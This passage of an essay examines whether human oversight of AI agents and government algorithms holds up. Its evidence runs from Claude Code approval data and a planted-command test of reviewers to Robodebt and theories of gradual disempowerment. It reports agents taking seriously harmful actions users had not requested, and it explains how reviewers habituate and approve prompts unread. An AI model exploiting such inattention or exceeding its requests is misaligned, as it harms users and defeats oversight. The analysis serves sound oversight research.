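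Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions chose it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

Anthropic interprets the combination as a change in how users supervise the agent, with new users approving each step and experienced users letting it run and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, people still review the work they delegate, but they do it while the agent is working instead of before each action.

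The figures only partly support that interpretation. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing permission, but a user with auto-approval has to interrupt it, so some of the extra interruptions replace refusals. In 32% of cases users interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue on their own. These interruptions suggest that users were watching, but they don't show how many harmful actions users missed.

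Experienced users may also have wanted more automation than others from the start, because they were unusually enthusiastic. The analysis covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

Some evidence suggests that users' trust is justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It was sensible to intervene less if the agent needed less correction. However, Claude itself classified which tasks were hard and which succeeded. Programming is also unusually easy to check afterwards, because a user can run the finished program to see whether it works.

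Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If people can undo nearly everything an agent does, they have less reason to approve each step in advance. But 0.8% of this sample is still about 8,000 actions, and people whose agents often take irreversible actions still have reason to approve them first. The figure also describes other companies' agents, so it is not evidence of what Claude Code's users allowed.

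A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of these actions. The true share is probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. But some customers may have reviewed the results later, where Anthropic couldn't observe it. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67% of actions) than for the simplest ones (87%). One would expect the opposite if people checked most where mistakes were most likely. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

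### Permission prompts and planted commands

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users who still received permission prompts approved 97% of them. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

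Anthropic suggests that many users were clicking by reflex, but the 97% approval rate does not establish this. Most commands are routine and safe, and if fewer than 3% deserved refusal, even a perfect reviewer would have approved more than 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. They were evidently willing to refuse some requests, though a person may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

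A test with planted commands provides better evidence because it measures h directly. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would record. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it.

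Testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The planted commands were clearly dangerous at every stage, so the decline cannot be a sensible response to fewer mistakes. But a loss of attention may not explain all of it. Each session contained only one planted command, so the decline compares different sessions, and testers who got through 50 or more prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

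The test may exaggerate how careless programmers are with their own work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files or customers of their own to protect. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Even if programmers caught three times as many such commands on their own projects, they would still miss more than half.

Records of real use confirm that harmful actions get past human approval, but don't show how often. Anthropic had an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those in which the user approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Deleting rows from a company's live database would count as seriously harmful. Flagged sessions are more likely than most to contain such actions, so the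 rate across all sessions is presumably much lower.

Anthropic used these data to justify replacing most permission prompts by default with an automated check, which had stopped far more of the planted commands than the testers had. The company has a commercial interest in the change, because customers get more work from an agent that doesn't stop to ask for permission. Its test also compared the check with people quickly approving one prompt after another, which is probably the weakest form of human review. The test did not include a programmer who reads a short list of risky actions once a day. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

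### Why reviewers catch fewer mistakes

Rare mistakes are harder to catch than common ones, even for people who are trying. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a target object in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. So as a system improves, its reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of its remaining mistakes.

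Fewer mistakes can get through even when reviewers pay less attention, if the system itself has improved. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes, so that 1% of outputs are wrong and get through. If a better system is wrong 1% of the time and its reviewer catches only half of the mistakes, 0.5% get through. Users are safer, and someone who looked only at outcomes would conclude that their trust was justified. The danger is mistakes that are rare but very harmful, because a low average error rate is weak evidence about them.

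Through habituation, people stop responding to a signal that keeps appearing with no consequence, whatever they believe about the system. A programmer who has approved 50 harmless commands may approve the next one before reading it. Habituation would explain why testers stopped fewer commands later in a session. It would also explain why users who approve almost every permission prompt still reject many plans, because plans appear less often and each one is different.

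Time pressure can reduce checking even when the reviewer is alert. If a programmer receives 200 prompts in a day and needs 15 seconds to understand each one, proper review takes 50 minutes. An employer who expects the programmer to spend that time on other work has in effect decided that most prompts will be approved unread. Doctors who examine more patients in the same hours face similar pressure, so the increased workload in the Polish centres is important when interpreting that study.

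Loss of skill would be the hardest of these problems to reverse. Rest can restore a reviewer's attention, and a manager can reduce the number of prompts, but someone who has forgotten how to do the task has to practice it without the system. The evidence for such a loss is still limited, because the endoscopy study cannot separate lost skill from lower effort, heavier workloads or a change in patients. The mammography experiment shows why lost skill would matter, because the least experienced readers were the most easily misled by wrong suggestions.

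Judges were much less exposed to these pressures. They saw a risk score only once per case, and they disagreed with it often enough that accepting it never became automatic. They had also decided bail and sentences without scores for years, and they still practised that skill every day. Most importantly, they had their own aims, such as sparing young defendants from prison or avoiding blame for a release that went wrong. A programmer usually has the same immediate goal as the agent, which is to finish the task, so a prompt to approve the next command is mainly a delay.

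## Whether oversight is lost in small steps

A programmer who switches off permission prompts can switch them back on the next day. An organisation that has handed over a whole area of work may find it much harder to take back, because the people who did the work have left or forgotten how. Some writers fear that people could lose control of important decisions this way without choosing to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

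The argument rests on four claims:

1. People accept delegation when little is at stake or when a person reviews the result.
2. Using a system makes people willing to delegate more to it.
3. Review becomes less effective while remaining formally in place.
4. Many steps, each easy to reverse, add up to a dependence that is hard to reverse, because the skills, staff and alternatives have gone.

If all four are true, people could end up with an arrangement they would have refused at the start.

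### A benefits office in three stages

An imaginary benefits office shows how the steps might follow one another:

| Stage | What the software does | What an officer does | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Ranks files by how likely they are to contain a mistake | Decides every case | Managers, and probably most claimants if asked |
| Drafting | Writes a proposed decision | Reads the draft and signs it | Managers |
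| Deciding by default | Issues the decision unless an officer objects within two days | Looks at a few cases | Managers |

Claimants might well consent to an algorithm sorting their claims, since an officer still decides. When the algorithm starts drafting decisions, an officer still signs them, so the office may see no need to ask claimants again. But an officer who has to sign 60 drafts in an eight-hour day has only eight minutes for each. Managers can then justify letting the algorithm decide by default by pointing out that officers signed nearly every draft, though officers who had stopped reading the drafts would have signed them too. The office ends up assuming that claimants consent to drafting and deciding by default, when they have consented only to sorting.

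Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, went almost directly from sorting cases to deciding them by default. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, describes the change from inside the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office. The Department of Human Services had compared benefit records with tax records since 1991. Officers investigated each discrepancy it pursued, about 20,000 a year, by asking for payslips and, if necessary, writing to the employer. In July 2016 the department introduced an online system that sent about 20,000 letters a week. If people did not enter their past earnings, the system spread their income from tax records evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average. Officers had previously been allowed to do this only after trying every other way of finding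 the real figures.

Averaging could create a false debt. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their tax record would show $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat the person as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing.

The department treated silence as acceptance, although many former claimants had moved and never received the letter. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the proposal that went to ministers on a cabinet committee did not mention averaging and promised that the department would not change how it assessed income. So Robodebt fits the part of the argument about assumed consent, but not the part about small steps, because the department expected to make 783,000 assessments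 in the first year, nearly 40 times as many as before.

### Willingness and competition

The evidence for the first claim is good. People were much more willing to use a forecasting model when they could adjust it slightly, and many Americans accept AI in healthcare if a person reviews its work.

The evidence that use leads to more delegation is weaker. In the 2026 survey of everyday tasks, people who had already used AI were slightly more willing to delegate to it, and programmers with more experience of AI auto-approved more often, but this may be because enthusiasts use AI more. In other cases, people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and Virginia's judges relied less on theirs as the years passed. Use probably increases delegation mainly when a system works well and its users can see that it does, in which case at least some of the extra trust is justified.

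However, oversight may be lost even if people don't become more willing to delegate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition would be the main cause. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to companies that let AI decide faster and more cheaply, so a manager who dislikes delegating might still do it to keep the company alive. Governments would face similar pressure from rival states. Employers and workers would also have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to take over, so those skills could decline before the automation arrives.

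Benefits offices have no competitors, but pressure to save money can have the same effect. Robodebt's designers were looking for savings. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authorities had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for the detection work. It didn't matter in either case whether claimants were willing to have a computer judge them.

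### Review that never worked

Lawmakers often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a token reviewer. Fourteen stress the reviewer's freedom to disagree, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

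Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. They follow wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm they usually make the decision worse. The task is awkward because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then expect the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

Green's second argument is that requiring oversight can legitimise a flawed system without correcting it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But the score has no purpose unless it changes some sentences, and if it does, the court was relying on judges to correct a tool whose accuracy it doubted. Oversight can also shift blame to junior staff. After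 Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green's case is strongest on accuracy, but reviewers can also pursue aims that an algorithm leaves out. Virginia's judges did this when they were lenient with young defendants, although Green doubts that people can balance such aims properly once they have seen a score. Reviewers do sometimes correct an algorithm, and Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of its errors.

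In the experiment with planted commands described earlier, testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, so review can weaken with use. But some reviews could never have worked. In the Dutch affair, an official had to manually check each person a risk model flagged as a possible fraudster. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the official received no information about why the score was high. Even a fully alert reviewer could not have told whether the score had a sound basis. Rest and shorter queues can help a tired reviewer, but they would not have provided the missing information.

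### From dependence to permanent loss

Staffing shows how reversible steps can add up. Suppose the imaginary office has 100 trained officers, a tenth of those remaining leave each year, and the office replaces none of them. In any year it could easily change course by hiring a few people. After five years 59 officers remain, after ten years 35, and after twenty years 12. Suppose also that each officer can train one newcomer at a time, that training takes two years, and that nobody leaves during the rebuilding. Returning to full strength would then take two years if rebuilding began after five years, four if it began after ten, and about six if it began after twenty. If every officer has left, nobody remains to train newcomers.

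*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) likewise argues that each time an institution bypasses its staff, they become less able to judge the next case, which makes bypassing them again look sensible. The mechanism is plausible, but the Polish endoscopy study is only weak evidence that professionals lose skill this way.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of meaningful influence with no realistic way to restore it, and does not count dependence or temporary delegation. By that definition, an office that needs six years to rebuild is in serious trouble but has not lost control permanently, because voters can still elect a government that hires officers.

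Kulveit and colleagues argue that this last safeguard could fail too. Governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI does most of the work and generates the revenue that funds the state, governments have less reason to listen to citizens. They compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Elections and oversight boards could continue while officials rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them. Voters might struggle to reverse this, since companies that profit from AI could spend some of their profits influencing politics and public opinion.

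This part of the argument is a forecast. The oil states show that a government can become less responsive when it doesn't need its citizens' taxes, but they still rely on human soldiers and officials, and no state has yet been able to do without them.

### Objections to the argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes replying to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies and could tax AI's income. The few leaders in charge of states and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and honest AI systems could warn them in time. The argument therefore seems convincing only if AI does not do what people want or power is concentrated in a few hands. The reply also argues that giving decisions to well-behaved AI may be good, since people are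 often selfish and incompetent. The benefits office gives this some support, because if the software really decides claims more fairly, going back to officers would harm claimants.

According to the same reply, a slow process leaves time to respond. That depends on whether people can see what is happening. The Dutch tax authorities adopted their risk model in 2013, but the public did not learn of the affair until 2018.

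In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the sociological objection that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest and political conflict. They therefore portray a society sliding into disaster without real opposition. The criticism has force, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise, and they answer that the same economic pressures would weaken the institutions people would use to resist. The two sides therefore disagree about how strong resistance would be, and past reversals offer some evidence on that question.

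Oversight may also change form without disappearing. Experienced programmers approved fewer steps in advance but interrupted their agent more often, and an automated check stopped far more planted commands than the human testers did. If a machine checks better than a tired person, requiring the person to do the checking makes the system less safe. But someone still has to decide what the automated check should stop and find out what it misses. That job takes human skill, and replacing the reviewer leaves fewer people with everyday practice in the work.

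People's continued refusal to delegate some decisions offers less protection than it seems to. Many Americans reject any role for AI in deciding health insurance claims, but an insurer can adopt the software without asking them. Refusal slows delegation mainly where people can go elsewhere or vote on it.

### Three failures and what followed

Britain's reversal was the fastest. The 2020 school exams were cancelled because of Covid-19, and the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to calculate grades in England. Within days of the A-level results, the government abandoned the algorithm, and Ofqual agreed to "award grades on the basis of what teachers submitted", according to Civil Service World's *Stats regulator to review Ofqual algorithm used to award A-Level grades*. Teachers had already supplied those grades, and nobody had lost their skills after one summer with an algorithm. Hundreds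 of thousands of families also received their results at about the same time and could compare them.

Going back to human judgement led to grade inflation. Teachers decided the grades again in 2021, with only light checks, and the share of A-levels graded A or above reached 44.3%, up from 25.2% before the pandemic, according to Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests*. Failure can also make institutions too cautious about using models, rather than leading them to delegate steadily more. In *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models*, the Office for Statistics Regulation worried that public bodies would avoid useful models for fear of a backlash.

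Robodebt took much longer to stop. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued to raise debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. It then repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. Lost skill does not seem to have caused the delay, since staff had warned that the debts were wrong and a pilot had indicated that about 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Outside oversight also failed. In 2017 Meers and colleagues accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had, but the commission later found that two departments had concealed information from the Ombudsman. The case shows that an institution can be unwilling to give up a system's savings long before it depends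 on the system to do the work.

The Dutch affair is clearer evidence of political accountability than of a clean return to human judgement. The tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, and the scandal brought down the cabinet in 2021. Amnesty International also blames harsh rules that treated a missing signature as fraud, so removing the risk model would have solved only part of the problem. In February 2020, a court ended SyRI, a separate Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* nonetheless questions how much such victories achieve.

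All three cases are evidence against the idea that delegation only ever increases. But they came to light because they harmed many people in ways that journalists, courts or parliaments could eventually establish. A system that makes fewer mistakes, or whose victims never learn that software was involved, might not provoke a reversal. The reversals also relied on teachers, judges, reporters and officials who could still judge cases for themselves, and Kulveit and colleagues expect these people to lose influence.

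### Remedies

Reserving human review for irreversible actions would give reviewers fewer and more varied cases, which should help them stay alert. The office would have to define "irreversible" by the effect on the claimant. It can restore a suspended payment in seconds, but that doesn't give back a home the claimant has already lost, as some Dutch families had. Reserving review in this way would also do little about gradual dependence, because decisions such as closing a training programme are not made through the software and would never be sent for review.

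An office could test whether officers are still paying attention by slipping 50 wrong drafts into the queue and making sure none reaches a claimant. If officers caught 25, their estimated detection rate would be 50%, give or take about 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. Planting mistakes would also make them more common, which should lead officers to search more carefully. The test would not measure how well officers catch kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

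Override rates are easier to publish but also easy to misread, since a low rate can mean that the software is good or that officers are careless. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. A target like that would encourage officers to reject good drafts just to lower their agreement rate. The rates would be informative if an office published them next to its results on planted mistakes.

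To deal with dependence more directly, officers could decide one case in ten before seeing the software's draft. They would keep their skills, and the office could compare their decisions with the software's. Green cites evidence that people can make better use of an algorithm when they commit to a preliminary decision first. But in an office with 1,000 cases a week that take an hour each, a tenth of the work would occupy about three full-time officers, and a manager under pressure to save money would be tempted to cut those jobs.

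A right to a human decision would make such cuts harder, because the office would need enough officers to honour it. It would do less to protect individuals. Green points out that people usually have to ask for human review after an automated decision has already harmed them, and many don't know they can. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments provide a clear route to review, explain plainly that they use automated decisions, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a public body to audit such systems, so that claimants would not have to find the faults themselves.

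Green would require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify it in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval. Publishing the results of Robodebt's pilot would probably have been enough to stop the scheme. But approval at the start does not cover later changes. To prevent drift, the benefits office would need fresh approval when it moved from sorting to drafting, and again before it let software decide by default.

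### Article 14 and the British proposal

The European Union has written some of these ideas into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for problems, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These requirements are more specific than most of the policies Green surveyed, but they don't set a minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must catch.

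The requirement does not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the duties that the EU planned to postpone. The final amendments took effect in July 2026 and moved the start of the duties for uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Annex III includes decisions about eligibility for essential public benefits, so it would cover the imaginary office. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the duties begin in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

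On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. His main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, which could remove control much faster than gradual changes in office routine. Britain will seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four proposed principles for the agreement. The first is that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it goes wrong and step in. In a benefits office, stepping in requires officers who can recognise a bad decision and do the work while the software is off. None of the four principles covers keeping such people trained and employed.
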